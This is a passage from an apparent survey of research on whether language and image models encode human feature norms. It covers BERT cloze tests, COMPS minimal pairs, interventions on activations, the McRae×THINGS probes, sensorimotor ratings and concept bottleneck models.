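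The larger version of BERT did best with "Most balloons are …", which produced a correct adjective for 287 nouns, or 56 percent. The smaller version did so for at most 222. These are low scores for a test that allows ten guesses. With two of the singular frames, BERT did worse than a list of the words that most often precede the noun in Google's counts of short phrases.

Plural frames mostly worked better than singular ones, perhaps because they are more natural. "Apples are red" occurs 919 times in Google's counts and "an apple is red" only 278 times. If such a small change in wording affects the score, a failure with one frame is weak evidence that the model lacks the information.

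Some of the apparent failures were reasonable answers. For *mittens*, the norms list *knitted* and *colourful*, while BERT predicted words such as *white*, *red*, *thick* and *short*. For *butterfly*, it predicted five colours instead of *colourful*. Other predictions were plainly wrong, such as *destroyed* and *closed* after "All balloons are".

Two linguistics postgraduates judged BERT's ten predictions for each of 90 nouns. Of these 900 predictions, 89 matched the norms, but both judges accepted 224. The norms therefore understate how often BERT was right, although it was still wrong most of the time. One judge accepted 426 predictions and the other 291, so people disagree about which adjectives describe a property of a thing rather than a passing state.

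Apidianaki and Garí Soler also compared BERT's predictions with what a classifier could recover from its embeddings. They used existing judgements of whether a feature holds for all, most, some, few or none of the things a noun names. They hid the first word of sentences such as "… bananas are healthy". BERT should rank *all* above *some* when nearly everything the noun names has the feature, and *some* above *all* otherwise. When both words were among the smaller BERT model's top ten predictions, *all* ranked higher for 56 percent of the features that nearly everything the noun names has. It also ranked higher for about 66 percent of the other features, where *some* should have.

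A logistic regression trained on the same model's embeddings did better. It separated typical adjectives from others with 66 percent accuracy, compared with about 50 percent for guessing, even though none of the test adjectives had appeared in its training data. Training BERT itself on the task raised accuracy to 70 percent.

The embeddings therefore seem to contain some information that doesn't show up in the predictions. However, the classifier's results may partly reflect the type of sentence used to get the embeddings. Apidianaki and Garí Soler looked for a real sentence containing each adjective and noun, but found none for 588 of the 1,566 pairs and used a short sentence such as "raspberries are edible" instead. Real sentences were available for some of the atypical pairs because those pairs had been taken from the same collection of text.

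### Ranking adjectives with help from pictures

*Visualizing the Obvious* (Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2022) gave most of its models a fixed set of adjectives to rank for each noun. One test used the same 509 McRae nouns and 209 adjectives from the norms, and another used 400 adjectives from the CSLB norms. A third used 109 things with a typical colour and eleven colour words. The fixed set stops models from answering with synonyms outside it, but an adjective that is true of a noun still counts as wrong if people listed it only for other nouns.

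Yang and colleagues expected language models to have trouble with visible properties, which writers often leave out, and image models to have trouble with abstract ones. They therefore combined the language model RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, with CLIP. CLIP trained on 400 million pictures with captions, learning to give each picture an embedding similar to its caption's. To score *yellow* for a noun, the team collected ten pictures of the thing from the web and measured their average similarity to the phrase "An object with the property of yellow". The combined rank of an adjective a is

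rank(a) = (1 − c) × rank in RoBERTa + c × rank in CLIP,

where c is the concreteness of the adjective on a scale from 0 to 1. Colour words average 0.82, so their rank depends mostly on CLIP. One version of the method takes c from human ratings, and another uses a regression to predict it.

The table gives the percentage of nouns for which the top-ranked adjective was correct.

| Method | McRae | CSLB | Colours |
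|---|---|---|---|
| Google phrase counts | 23.4 | 27.9 | 44.0 |
| RoBERTa | 24.6 | 34.1 | 48.6 |
| GPT-3 | 37.9 | 47.0 | 74.3 |
| CLIP | 28.5 | 29.2 | 84.4 |
| RoBERTa and CLIP, rated concreteness | 40.1 | 48.5 | 83.5 |
| RoBERTa and CLIP, predicted concreteness | 39.9 | 49.9 | 88.1 |

GPT-3's results are not strictly comparable because it wrote ten adjectives of its own instead of ranking the set. On the McRae norms, RoBERTa was hardly better than counting how often each adjective comes before the noun. With five guesses instead of one, counting was right for 65.2 percent of nouns, more than any single model, while the combination that used rated concreteness reached 76.2 percent.

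Most of the improvement on the two sets of norms comes from combining two models, and the concreteness scores add little. A plain average of the two ranks was right for 38.7 percent of McRae nouns and 48.3 percent of CSLB nouns. Concreteness mattered more for colours, where the plain average was right only 71.6 percent of the time.

To see which adjectives were harder to predict, Yang and colleagues took McRae nouns with at least two listed adjectives and tested each noun's most and least concrete adjectives separately, such as *yellow* and *annoying* for *dandelion*. Language models such as RoBERTa and GPT-2 did better on the abstract adjectives, while CLIP did better on the concrete ones. GPT-3 was the only language model that did better on the concrete adjectives. Text alone can therefore be enough to predict visible properties well, at least for a larger model.

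Some predictions had little to do with the noun. RoBERTa's top five adjectives were *male*, *healthy*, *white*, *black* and *small* for both *mittens* and *penguin*. GPT-3 began its list with *tart*, *acidic*, *sweet*, *juicy* and *smooth* for twenty nouns. Most were fruits, but they included *cap* and *cape*. The example list in GPT-3's prompt, for *kiwi*, began with the same five words in the same order.

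### Pairs of sentences

A blank can have many correct answers, and a single blank doesn't easily fit a feature of several words, such as *has striped patterns*. Misra and colleagues avoided both problems with minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ in one respect. "A robin can fly" is true and "A penguin can fly" is false, so a model that represents this feature correctly should give *can fly* a higher probability after *a robin* than after *a penguin*. For each pair, they compared

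log p(can fly | A robin) with log p(can fly | A penguin).

Because both sentences in a pair contain the same feature, it doesn't matter how common the phrase *can fly* is. Linguists have long used such pairs to test grammar. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) identifies the labels as the method's weak point, because speakers may not agree with the intended contrast.

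Missing entries in the norms are again the weak point. In the CSLB set, people listed *can breathe* for only 6 of 152 animals. Misra and colleagues therefore built their 49,280 sentence pairs from a version with 521 concepts and 3,645 features, in which they had filled such gaps by hand.

They chose the wrong concept in four ways. One was to pick at random from the concepts that lack the feature. The other three were to pick the concept most similar to the right one, based on their places in WordNet's category tree, the features they share in the norms, or their GloVe embeddings. For *has striped patterns* and the right concept *zebra*, the four wrong concepts were *bat*, *horse*, *deer* and *giraffe*.

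The 22 models did well when the wrong concept was chosen at random, and even the weakest got 71 percent of those pairs right. They did up to 25 points worse when the wrong concept was similar to the right one, and the three kinds of similarity gave much the same results. The largest model, GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, scored highest on similar concepts but got only 76 percent right, compared with 50 percent for guessing. It preferred the right concept to all four wrong ones in just 53 percent of cases, compared with 6.25 percent for guessing.

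Sommerauer's probes also failed mostly on words similar to things with the opposite label. An average over all pairs would hide this weakness.

Taxonomic features were again the easiest. The best models ranked the right concept above all four wrong ones in 71 percent of cases for taxonomic features, 57 for functional, 50 for visual, 48 for encyclopaedic and 43 for other perceptual features. Unlike most earlier studies, Misra and colleagues found only a small gap between perceptual features and the other non-taxonomic ones. They suspect the gap was smaller because missing labels had been filled in. People had listed *has teeth* for only 45 of the 67 concepts that have them, so earlier studies would have marked correct predictions about the other 22 as errors.

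### Passing a feature to a new word

A model might simply repeat "robins can fly" from its training text. To rule this out, Misra and colleagues used sentences in which a made-up word inherits the feature from a known animal, as in "A wug is a robin. Therefore, a wug can fly." The incorrect version replaces "robin" with "penguin". They used only the pairs about animals for this test.

Models could still succeed by associating *robin* with *fly*, without connecting either word to *wug*. The next test therefore puts both animals in the text and gives each its own made-up word. The two versions differ only in which made-up word gets the feature. The table shows an example with GPT-J's scores and the average accuracy of all 22 models on each kind of pair. A score closer to zero means a higher probability.

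| Text before "has hooves" | Score for the correct version | Score for the incorrect version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A horse / A dog | −3.83 | −4.96 | 67.1% |
| A fep is a horse (or a dog). Therefore, a fep | −2.15 | −3.39 | 68.9% |
| A wug is a dog. A fep is a horse. Therefore, a fep / a wug | −2.92 | −2.90 | 59.2% |
| A fep is a horse. A wug is a dog. Therefore, a fep / a wug | −3.62 | −3.09 | 47.2% |

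Adding one made-up word slightly raised average accuracy. This doesn't mean that the models were reasoning from what they knew about the animals, because in 41 percent of the cases where a model got the plain sentence wrong, it got the version with a made-up word right. For example, a model could give *can fly* a higher probability for a wug that is a robin than for a wug that is a penguin, yet give it a higher probability for penguins than for robins.

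A distracting sentence lowered accuracy by about ten points when it came first and by about 22 when it came just before the conclusion, where average accuracy was no better than chance. The overall pattern was the same among pairs that a model had judged correctly without the distractor. Left-to-right models such as GPT-2 and GPT-J did especially badly when the distractor came just before the conclusion, and the larger ones did worse than the smaller ones. GPT-J scored 26 points below chance, so it tended to assign the feature to whichever made-up word had appeared most recently. BERT and related models also became less accurate, but the distractor's position had no consistent effect on them.

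These errors may have less to do with features than with keeping track of names. GPT-J gave *has hooves* a higher probability after *horse* than after *dog* in the simple sentences, and failed only when it also had to keep track of which of two new words meant *horse*. The experiment tests both abilities together, so a low score doesn't show which one is missing. Misra and colleagues didn't test people, and they say that how well people would resist the distraction is an open question.

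Misra and colleagues also tested GPT-3 and its successor GPT-3.5 on 1,200 pairs of each kind. The strongest versions got about 91 percent right with one made-up word, but every GPT-3 model scored below chance when the distractor came last. The additional training behind GPT-3.5 did not clearly improve the results. Current models are far more capable, so these failures shouldn't be taken as limits of language models in general.

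Other researchers have since built minimal pairs of this kind in more languages. *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024) introduces Chinese and German versions, which native speakers corrected after machine translation. *XCOMPS* (2025) is another multilingual benchmark.

### Does a model pass features on by category or by similarity?

Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra found that both category and similarity affect property inheritance in language models. To separate the two, they used made-up properties, so that knowledge of real ones couldn't help. In a typical prompt, they told the model that birds are daxable and asked it to answer yes or no to whether robins are daxable. They then measured how much of the probability for these two answers went to "yes".

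Half of their 4,032 noun pairs consisted of a category and one of its members. In the other half, the second noun was not a member, but could be very similar to the category or very different from it. For *bird*, *bee* is a similar non-member and *cabinet* a dissimilar one. One measure of similarity came from word-sense embeddings, and the other from embeddings fitted to people's choices of the odd one out among three things.

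The four models, which had 2 to 9 billion parameters, gave the expected answer for 79 to 90 percent of pairs. Category membership affected their answers more than similarity did. For example, a spear looks more like a garden tool than a hose does, but it isn't one. When the premise was that garden tools have the property, the largest model gave "yes" a probability of 0.99 for *shovel*, 0.76 for *hose*, 0.55 for *spear* and 0.01 for *ham*.

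People show a similar effect. In experiments by the psychologist Steven Sloman, participants were more willing to extend a property of birds to robins than to penguins, even though they agreed that penguins are birds. A model that does this isn't necessarily making a mistake by human standards, though Sloman never tested animals that aren't birds, such as bats.

### Swapping part of an activation

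These answers depend on both category and similarity, but they don't show whether the two are separate inside the model. To find out, Rodriguez and colleagues used distributed alignment search. They hypothesized that at some point the model computes whether the second noun is a kind of the first, and that this intermediate result determines its answer. If so, replacing the result with one from another prompt should change the answer predictably.

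For example, the first prompt might be about birds and orchids, where the answer should be "no", and the second about birds and robins, where it should be "yes". The test has five steps.

1. The researchers run the model on the second prompt and save its activation h₂ at one layer and one word.
2. They run it on the first prompt up to the same place, where the activation is h₁.
3. They multiply both activations by a rotation matrix R, which describes the same activations along new axes. Information about a category is usually spread over many units, and the right rotation can gather it into a limited set of coordinates.
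4. They replace those coordinates of the first activation with the ones from the second, and rotate the result back.
5. The model finishes processing the first prompt from the altered activation, and the researchers check whether its answer has changed to "yes".

In a formula, the altered activation is

h′ = Rᵀ[(1 − m) ∘ Rh₁ + m ∘ Rh₂],

where m is 1 for the coordinates to replace and 0 for the rest, and ∘ multiplies entry by entry. The method learns which rotation and coordinates to use from 3,000 prompts, while the model's own weights stay fixed. The score is the share of about 1,000 other cases in which the swap leads to the answer that the hypothesis predicts.

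Because the method involves training, it could force the model into new behaviour instead of showing how it normally works. As a check, Rodriguez and colleagues trained swaps that had to produce the irrelevant words *chart* and *view* in place of "yes" and "no". These swaps always scored lower than the real ones. The real swaps worked best around the last part of the second noun, in the middle layers of the largest model. They had little effect at the first noun.

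At the best places, the swaps gave the predicted answer 80 to 90 percent of the time. The researchers then applied the same swaps only to the difficult pairs, which were members dissimilar to their category and non-members similar to it. When similarity was measured from the odd-one-out choices, the best scores fell from 0.80–0.85 to 0.63–0.67. When it was measured between word senses, they fell by only about 3 to 5 points. Swaps trained only on similar members and dissimilar non-members, which fit either explanation, also did substantially worse on the difficult pairs.

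Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the same part of the activation that determines the models' answers carries information about both category and similarity. But some of the drop may have a simpler cause. The score compares the model's answer with the correct one, and a model that already tends to get difficult pairs wrong will often get them wrong after a successful swap too.

Category membership works in only one direction, since robins are birds but birds aren't robins. When the researchers reversed the two nouns in pairs with a true category relation, the models changed from "yes" to "no" in only 24 to 49 percent of cases. This may not be an error either, because people also generalize from robins to birds. But it is more evidence that the models respond partly to whether two things belong together, not only to which one is the category.

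Unlike a probe, these swaps change the model's answers, so they show that the model uses the information. But the properties were invented, so the swaps don't show whether a model relies on a feature such as *has wheels*. To test a feature from the norms in a similar way, researchers would have to find the part of an activation that carries it and check whether changing that part affects the model's judgments only of sentences about that feature.

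### Why one pair can mislead

Researchers who study stereotypes also often compare the probability of a phrase after two different nouns. To test for the stereotype that boys are good at maths, they compare the probability of *are good at math* after *boys* and after *girls*. Stepanova, Titov and colleagues (2026) show in *The Missing Minimal Pair* that a single comparison of this kind can lead to the wrong conclusion.

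They measured the average log-probability per token of each phrase in the language model Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters.

| Phrase | After *boys* | After *girls* | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| are good at math | −3.15 | −2.82 | −0.33 |
| are bad at math | −3.26 | −2.78 | −0.48 |

Going by the first row alone, the model associates girls with being good at maths. But the second row would just as easily show that it associates them with being bad at maths. Both phrases are more probable after *girls*, perhaps because of how the words combine and not because of any belief about ability. Subtracting the second difference from the first cancels this general preference:

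(−0.33) − (−0.48) = 0.15.

The result is positive, so being good rather than bad at maths is associated slightly more with boys, the opposite of what one would infer from the first row. Stepanova and colleagues found such contradictions in 17 to 30 percent of the stereotypes they tested, depending on the model and language.

The same problem could affect the pairs in *COMPS*. Comparing the same phrase, such as *can fly*, after two nouns controls for how common the phrase is, but not for whether one noun makes such phrases more probable in general. If *can fly* is more probable after *robin* than after *penguin*, it would help to know whether *can swim* is too.

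To check their approach against something with known answers, Stepanova and colleagues turned to the McRae norms. They found 12 pairs of opposite features, such as *cold* and *hot* or *hard* and *soft*, with a median of 17 concepts per pair. For each concept they compared sentences such as "The oven is hot" and "The oven is cold". If x and y are the average log-probabilities per token of the two features, the model's preference for the first is

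q = eˣ / (eˣ + eʸ).

The corresponding human value is the first feature's production frequency divided by the sum of both features' frequencies, with a small constant added. This value is nearly always close to 0 or 1, because people who describe an oven may mention heat but hardly ever cold. The team therefore replaced it with a label showing which feature people had listed, and tested whether q tended to be higher for concepts with one label than for concepts with the other.

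They generally did, in all nine models. *Warm* and *cool* were harder to separate, but the concepts listed for them include *cloak*, *nightgown*, *house* and *cucumber*, and it isn't obvious how a person would order these either. Comparing the two words for each concept has an advantage over ranking concepts by the probability of *hot* alone, because it removes the effect of nouns that make both words more probable.

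This supports using q to measure which of two opposite features a model associates with a thing. It supports the stereotype scores less directly, because Stepanova and colleagues calculate those by comparing such preferences between groups. It also doesn't test whether q reflects how many people listed a feature, because the labels discard the production frequencies. Like semantic projection, the method works only for features with opposites. Stepanova and colleagues avoided opposites formed with *not* where they could, because language models often handle negation badly.

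## Do models trained on images encode the features better?

Language models learn about the world from text, and many critics think text can't convey what things look, sound or feel like. *Do Multimodal Large Language Models and Humans Ground Language Similarly?* calls this the symbol grounding problem, the failure to connect the meaning of words to the world, and describes models that also learn from pictures as a possible solution. Theories of grounded cognition similarly claim that, for people, seeing and smelling flowers helps give the word *flower* its meaning. But people born with little or no sight respond to colour concepts much as sighted people do, so language may convey more about the senses than the critics assume.

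Researchers can use feature norms to partly test whether pictures supply what text lacks. If so, a probe should recover features such as *is yellow* more accurately from embeddings of pictures than from embeddings of words.

### Early comparisons

Collell and Moens (2016), in *Is an Image Worth More than a Thousand Words?*, ran this test on 43 McRae features, each with at least 25 positive concepts. They used the 400 concepts with enough photographs in ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million labelled pictures. AlexNet, a network trained to classify photographs, turned each picture into 4,096 numbers, which they averaged over up to 500 pictures of each concept. They then trained linear classifiers on these averages and, separately, on GloVe embeddings of the concepts' names.

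Neither source was better overall. Pictures generally did better on visible motion, colour, and shape and surface, while GloVe clearly did better on functional and encyclopaedic features. GloVe's advantage rests on only three functional and four encyclopaedic features. Results for taxonomic features were mixed, although pictures predicted *is a bird* better than GloVe did. Many of the same features were hard to predict from either source. One was *is soft*, probably because soft things neither look alike nor have names that occur in similar contexts.

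Derby, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *Using Sparse Semantic Embeddings Learned from Multimodal Text and Image Data*, combined text and image embeddings instead of comparing them. They used the resulting sparse embeddings, in which most values are zero, to predict how people describe things. Oneata and colleagues cite this study as evidence that text and images together predict norms better than either alone.

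### A fuller table of norms

Oneata and colleagues revisited the question with much larger models and a much fuller table, which they call McRae×THINGS. THINGS is a database of 1,854 kinds of object with more than 26,000 photographs. The team arrived at 278 features by dropping every McRae feature with fewer than five concepts and merging near-synonyms, such as *used by soldiers* and *used by the army*. They then asked GPT-4o whether each feature was a common trait of each THINGS concept, adding a short definition in case the concept's name was ambiguous. The roughly 515,000 questions cost $127.64.

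The purpose was to fill gaps in the norms, such as people listing teeth for tigers but not for cats. The number of positive concepts rose from 39 to 83 for *lays eggs* and from 121 to 299 for *is dangerous*. Much of this growth came from more than tripling the total number of concepts, and both features became rarer as a share of that total.

To check GPT-4o's labels, the team took one feature of each type and looked at the concepts for which people had listed it. GPT-4o also assigned the feature to 94 to 100 percent of those concepts. This check can detect only features that GPT-4o wrongly left out, since a model that answered "yes" to everything would have scored 100 percent. The probes therefore test agreement with GPT-4o's judgement, which may favour models trained on similar text.

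For image models, the team averaged the last layer's embeddings over all parts of a picture and then over all pictures of the concept. For Gemma and DeBERTa, they averaged embeddings over ten sentences containing the word. Each probe was a logistic regression, without the penalty on large weights that Lucy and Gauthier had used.

### Pictures and text come out about even

The table gives each model's selectivity on the listed features (higher is better). The last column gives the error in predicting Binder's ratings (lower is better).

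| Model | What it learned from | Selectivity, listed features | Error, Binder ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | Pictures with captions | 50.1 | 0.71 |
| Gemma | Text | 49.8 | 0.67 |
| CLIP, image encoder | Pictures with captions | 48.4 | 0.74 |
| Swin-V2 | Pictures, probably with class labels | 47.0 | 0.74 |
| DeBERTa | Text | 45.5 | 0.68 |
| DINOv2 | Pictures alone | 44.5 | 0.80 |
| Max ViT, 14 million pictures | Pictures with class labels | 43.3 | 0.84 |
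| CLIP, text encoder | Pictures with captions | 43.0 | 0.81 |
| GloVe | Text | 39.1 | 0.89 |
| ViT-MAE | Pictures alone | 35.6 | 0.94 |
| Max ViT, 1.3 million pictures | Pictures with class labels | 29.0 | 1.37 |
| SigLIP, untrained | Nothing | 15.4 | 1.43 |

Oneata and colleagues conclude that image encoders trained with language slightly outperform models trained only on text. But SigLIP's lead over Gemma is only 0.3 points, and Gemma's score varies by several points depending on how its embeddings are extracted. The team tried many extraction methods for Gemma but used only the last layer for the image encoders, which may have put the image encoders at a disadvantage.

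SigLIP also isn't a pure test of learning from images, because it was trained to match them with captions. Among the models trained without captions or class labels, DINOv2 did best. It beat GloVe by more than five points and came within a point of DeBERTa. More language training doesn't always help. PaliGemma's image encoder started as SigLIP's and was trained further with a language model, but its selectivity was 49.9, about the same as SigLIP's.

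On Binder's ratings, which use a seven-level scale, the two text models have the lowest root mean squared errors (the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual ratings). The test was small because only 155 of Binder's words are also in THINGS. Each regression trained on about 124 of them with no penalty on large weights, so it could easily overfit, and small differences in error aren't very informative. When the team instead split each feature's ratings at their median and predicted high or low, selectivity was 25.7 for Gemma, 25.5 for CLIP's image encoder and 25.2 for SigLIP.

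### Functions and facts from pictures

Taxonomic features, visible motion and taste were the easiest types to predict, although taste has only three features in the table. Image models generally did better than static word embeddings, and to some extent better than Gemma and DeBERTa. They also did better on the 55 functional and 48 encyclopaedic features, which one might expect text to convey better.

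Collell and Moens, by contrast, found nine years earlier that GloVe was clearly ahead on these two types. The later study has many more features of both types, larger models trained on far more pictures, and labels with fewer gaps, any of which could explain the change. A photograph can also reveal a good deal about what something is for, since a blade suggests cutting and a stove in the background suggests cooking.

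Scores for single features don't divide neatly into visible properties for image models and invisible ones for text models.

| Feature | Swin-V2 | CLIP, image encoder | CLIP, text encoder | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| has four legs | 78.5 | 76.6 | 71.6 | 75.7 |
| tastes sweet | 72.9 | 72.9 | 59.8 | 71.8 |
| is made of wood | 46.1 | 47.8 | 43.8 | 49.7 |
| is dangerous | 38.7 | 44.8 | 38.9 | 51.0 |

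Gemma has the best score for *is made of wood*, although people can usually see whether something is wooden. Its lead is much larger for *is dangerous*. Photographs don't show taste, but Swin-V2 and CLIP's image encoder predict *tastes sweet* slightly better than Gemma.

Some errors suggest what the probes relied on. Swin-V2 and CLIP's image encoder both labelled *tablecloth* as having four legs, probably because tablecloths usually appear on tables in photographs. CLIP's text encoder, which had learned from captions of such pictures, made the same mistake. All four models labelled *kangaroo* as having four legs. GPT-4o had answered "no" for that pair, but it isn't obvious that the models were wrong.

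### Had the best image-only model seen labels?

Oneata and colleagues open their project page with the claim that self-supervised vision models are surprisingly good at predicting features. These models learn from pictures without labels, for example by reconstructing hidden parts of them. If the claim holds, it would matter for the grounding debate, because a model could learn much of what people say about things without any information about their names.

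Swin-V2 scored 47.0, higher than any other model trained without captions or text. The models it beat include Max ViT, which had learned to classify the same 14 million pictures. Oneata and colleagues infer that learning from class labels seems to make a model's embeddings less like human descriptions.

However, the version of Swin-V2 that Oneata and colleagues tested had almost certainly learned from class labels. Their appendix names the exact file, and its Hugging Face page, *swinv2_large_window12_192.ms_in22k*, lists the model under image classification. *Swin Transformer V2* (2021), which introduced this family of models, describes a self-supervised method called SimMIM, but reports using it only for the two largest models, which have 658 million and 3 billion parameters. The model that Oneata and colleagues tested has 197 million.

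The supplement to *Swin Transformer V2* gives separate training instructions for the 3-billion-parameter model and the one that Oneata and colleagues tested. The larger model had a self-supervised stage before it trained on labels. The instructions for the smaller one include no such stage, and their image size and other settings match the file name. *SimMIM* (2021) is consistent with this, reporting that every model in its experiments except the 3-billion-parameter one used a smaller set of images. Hugging Face's page *Swin Transformer v2 (tiny-sized model)* explains how to use a smaller model from the same family to sort images into about 21,000 ImageNet classes without further training, which a model that had never seen class labels couldn't do.

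If so, Swin-V2 and Max ViT both learned from labels, and comparing them doesn't show whether labels do harm. In the table's one other relevant comparison, two models trained on the same 1.3 million pictures, ViT-MAE reached 35.6 without labels and Max ViT reached 29.0 with them. But their designs also differ, and the gap between Swin-V2 and the larger Max ViT shows that design alone can make a difference of almost four points. Oneata and colleagues also cite earlier research in which vision models trained with labels matched language models better than self-supervised ones did.

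A weaker claim still holds, because DINOv2 beat GloVe despite learning without labels or captions. Its embeddings do depend on human naming in one respect, since the team averaged them over pictures that people had grouped by object name.

### Taste or food?

A probe trained on pictures can also succeed by recognizing a category. Oneata and colleagues point out that the features *tastes good* and *tastes sweet* apply only to foods, and that every model they tested predicts *is food* well. Image models may therefore predict taste by recognizing food.

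To see how common the problem is, they calculated how concentrated each feature is in one of the broad categories in THINGS, such as food or animals, and correlated this concentration with the probes' selectivity. The correlation was 0.59 for CLIP's image encoder, 0.56 for SigLIP, 0.54 for Gemma and 0.34 for the untrained network. A correlation of 0.59 means that concentration accounts for about 35 percent of the variation in selectivity between features.

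Category information therefore seems to help image and text models about equally, so it probably doesn't explain why they score alike, though it may well raise all their scores. The measure also gives only the recall a probe would get by predicting the category, although Oneata and colleagues describe it as the precision. For example, everything that eats grass is an animal, so *eats grass* has the maximum share. A probe that answered "yes" for every animal would find all the grass-eaters, but most of its positive answers would be wrong. The correlation therefore can't show how well a probe could do by recognizing categories alone.

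Oneata and colleagues also found that mostly the same features are easy for image and text models. SigLIP's and Gemma's scores for individual features have a correlation of 0.93, and the team regards such figures as a sign that models trained on different data converge. But the untrained network's scores have a correlation of 0.73 with Gemma's. That network has learned nothing, so much of the agreement between scores must come from properties of the features themselves, such as how many positive concepts they have and how similar those concepts are.

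### Asking models for ratings

Some researchers have tested the grounding claim by asking language models for ratings instead of training probes, and their results look less favorable to training on text. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compares four models' ratings of about 4,442 words with human ratings from two sets of norms. The Glasgow norms have seven scales, including how pleasant and how exciting a word is. The Lancaster norms record how much people experience something through each of six senses and through actions with each of five body parts.

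The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini. Each received nearly the same instructions as the human participants and rated the words four times. Xu and colleagues then tested whether a model's ratings agreed with individual people's ratings less than people's ratings agreed with one another.

| Kind of scale | Comparisons (scales × models) | No evidence that the model agreed less than people did |
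|---|---|---|
| Glasgow scales | 28 | 16 |
| Senses | 24 | 4 |
| Actions | 20 | 2 |

GPT-4 produced all six successes on the senses and actions, so the results vary greatly between models. On the Glasgow scales, GPT-4 met this standard every time.

Xu and colleagues also used all the ratings of each kind (Glasgow, sensory or action) together to measure how similar the words were to each other, and compared the similarities from the models' ratings with those from people's. For the two OpenAI models, agreement with people was only slightly lower on the senses than on the Glasgow scales, but far lower on actions. For the two Google models, agreement was much lower on both the senses and actions. Xu and colleagues suggest that agreement was worst on actions partly because people describe movements less often in text.

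Hollander, in *Evaluating sensorimotor knowledge in large language models*, also gave models the original Lancaster instructions and likewise concluded that they struggle with sensorimotor knowledge. *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?* (2026) studies how further training affects this gap. Chlapanis and colleagues repeated two free property-listing experiments with 21 recent models and found that the models consistently differ from people in how they ground abstract concepts in experience.

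### Does training on pictures help with ratings?

GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM were trained only on text. To look for an effect of images, Xu and colleagues first measured how strongly each scale correlates with the visual scale in people's ratings. The correlation was 0.69 for how easily people can imagine a thing, but only 0.01 for taste. They then checked whether the models trained on images improved most on the scales closest to vision.

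The models trained on images improved more on scales closer to vision. Closeness to vision accounted for about 70 percent of the variation in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, and for 26 percent of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM. If GPT-4 had improved only on scales close to vision, it would be hard to explain that by its being a better model overall.

But the comparison with individual people is less clear. On taste, GPT-3.5's agreement with people was 2.79 standard deviations below people's agreement with each other, and GPT-4's was only 0.05 below. GPT-4 improved more on taste than on any other scale, including vision, even though taste is almost unrelated to vision in the ratings. GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in many ways besides being trained on pictures, and the companies have published little about how they trained these models. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this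 makes it difficult to isolate the effect of pictures.

### Why ratings and probes can disagree

Text-only models fall short on sensory ratings by Xu and colleagues' standard, yet a probe can predict listed features from Gemma about as well as from SigLIP. Both results can be true mainly because a probe trains on human answers. It can learn how people use a scale and which parts of an embedding are relevant, whereas a model prompted for a rating has to infer both from the instructions. A model's written answer may not reflect information in its internal state, as with the concreteness ratings in *Exploring Concreteness Through a Figurative Lens*.

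The questions also differ. A probe for *tastes sweet* makes a yes-or-no decision, and it can get most cases right by recognizing desserts and fruit. Someone rating how much they experience *flower* by smell has to give a degree, and raters also do this for verbs and abstract words. The mix of words doesn't seem to explain the results, however, because the pattern hardly changed when Xu and colleagues controlled for concreteness.

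Human ratings also set a higher standard than a probe's selectivity, which only measures how far the probe is above guessing. A model's ratings can correlate substantially with people's average ratings and still agree with individuals less than other people do.

The closest to a direct comparison is the Binder test by Oneata and colleagues, which trains probes to predict human ratings of experience. Gemma's error matched SigLIP's for colour (0.9) and was lower for taste (0.8 against 0.9) and smell (0.7 against 0.9). Sound was among the hardest dimensions for both models. With probes trained on these ratings, Gemma shows no sign of a particular weakness in the senses. But the test covers only 155 concrete objects, and SigLIP is a weak standard for taste, smell and sound, since pictures don't convey those either.

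## Can feature norms supply the attributes of a bottleneck model?

A concept bottleneck model first predicts named attributes from its input, such as the colour of a bird's wings and the shape of its beak, and then chooses a label, such as the bird's species, from those attributes alone. These attributes are the "concepts" in the name, and they correspond to the features in the norms. The label has to depend on them, whereas a probe can recover a feature from a model that doesn't use it.

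Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) named these models in *Concept Bottleneck Models* and described them with two functions:

ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ).

The function g turns an input x, such as a photograph, into attribute values, and f turns those values into a label. Since f receives nothing else, a person can look at the attributes to see what the label depended on. They can also correct an attribute and use f to recompute the label. Correcting an attribute doesn't work this way in a network that predicts the attributes and the label in parallel, because changing a predicted attribute has no effect on the label.

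### Four animals and four features

Suppose people have listed these features for four animals, with 1 for a listed feature and 0 for the rest.

| | has feathers | flies | swims | has hooves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| duck | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| penguin | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| horse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| donkey | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Let f choose the animal whose row is closest to the predicted attributes, measured by the sum of squared differences. For a photograph of a penguin, g predicts 0.9 for *has feathers*, 0.7 for *flies*, 0.8 for *swims* and 0.1 for *has hooves*. The distance is 0.15 to the duck's row and 0.55 to the penguin's, so f chooses "duck". Someone who reads the four values can see that the value for *flies* is wrong and set it to 0. The distances then become 1.06 and 0.06, so f chooses "penguin".

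No correction can separate the horse from the donkey, because their rows are identical. Every prediction is equally far from both, even if all four values are right. Adding *brays* would separate them, but a photograph doesn't show braying, so *has long ears* would work better.

Nothing in a picture of a standing penguin shows that it can't fly. The person who sets *flies* to 0 in the penguin example has therefore probably already recognized the penguin, and could have supplied the label directly. Corrections are most useful for attributes that people can check without knowing the label.

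### What the bottleneck costs

Koh and colleagues tested their models on two datasets. One has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes. The other has about 36,000 knee X-rays, which radiologists had graded for the severity of arthritis and for ten signs of it, such as bone spurs.

They trained the two functions in three ways. In the independent version, f learns from the true attributes. In the sequential version it learns from g's predictions, so it can allow for g's typical mistakes. The joint version trains both functions at once to minimize

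L + λ Σⱼ Lⱼ,

where L is the error on the label, Lⱼ is the error on attribute j, and a small λ gives priority to the label.

| Training | Wrong species | Wrong bird attributes | Error in the X-ray grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% | 0.418 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% | 0.418 |
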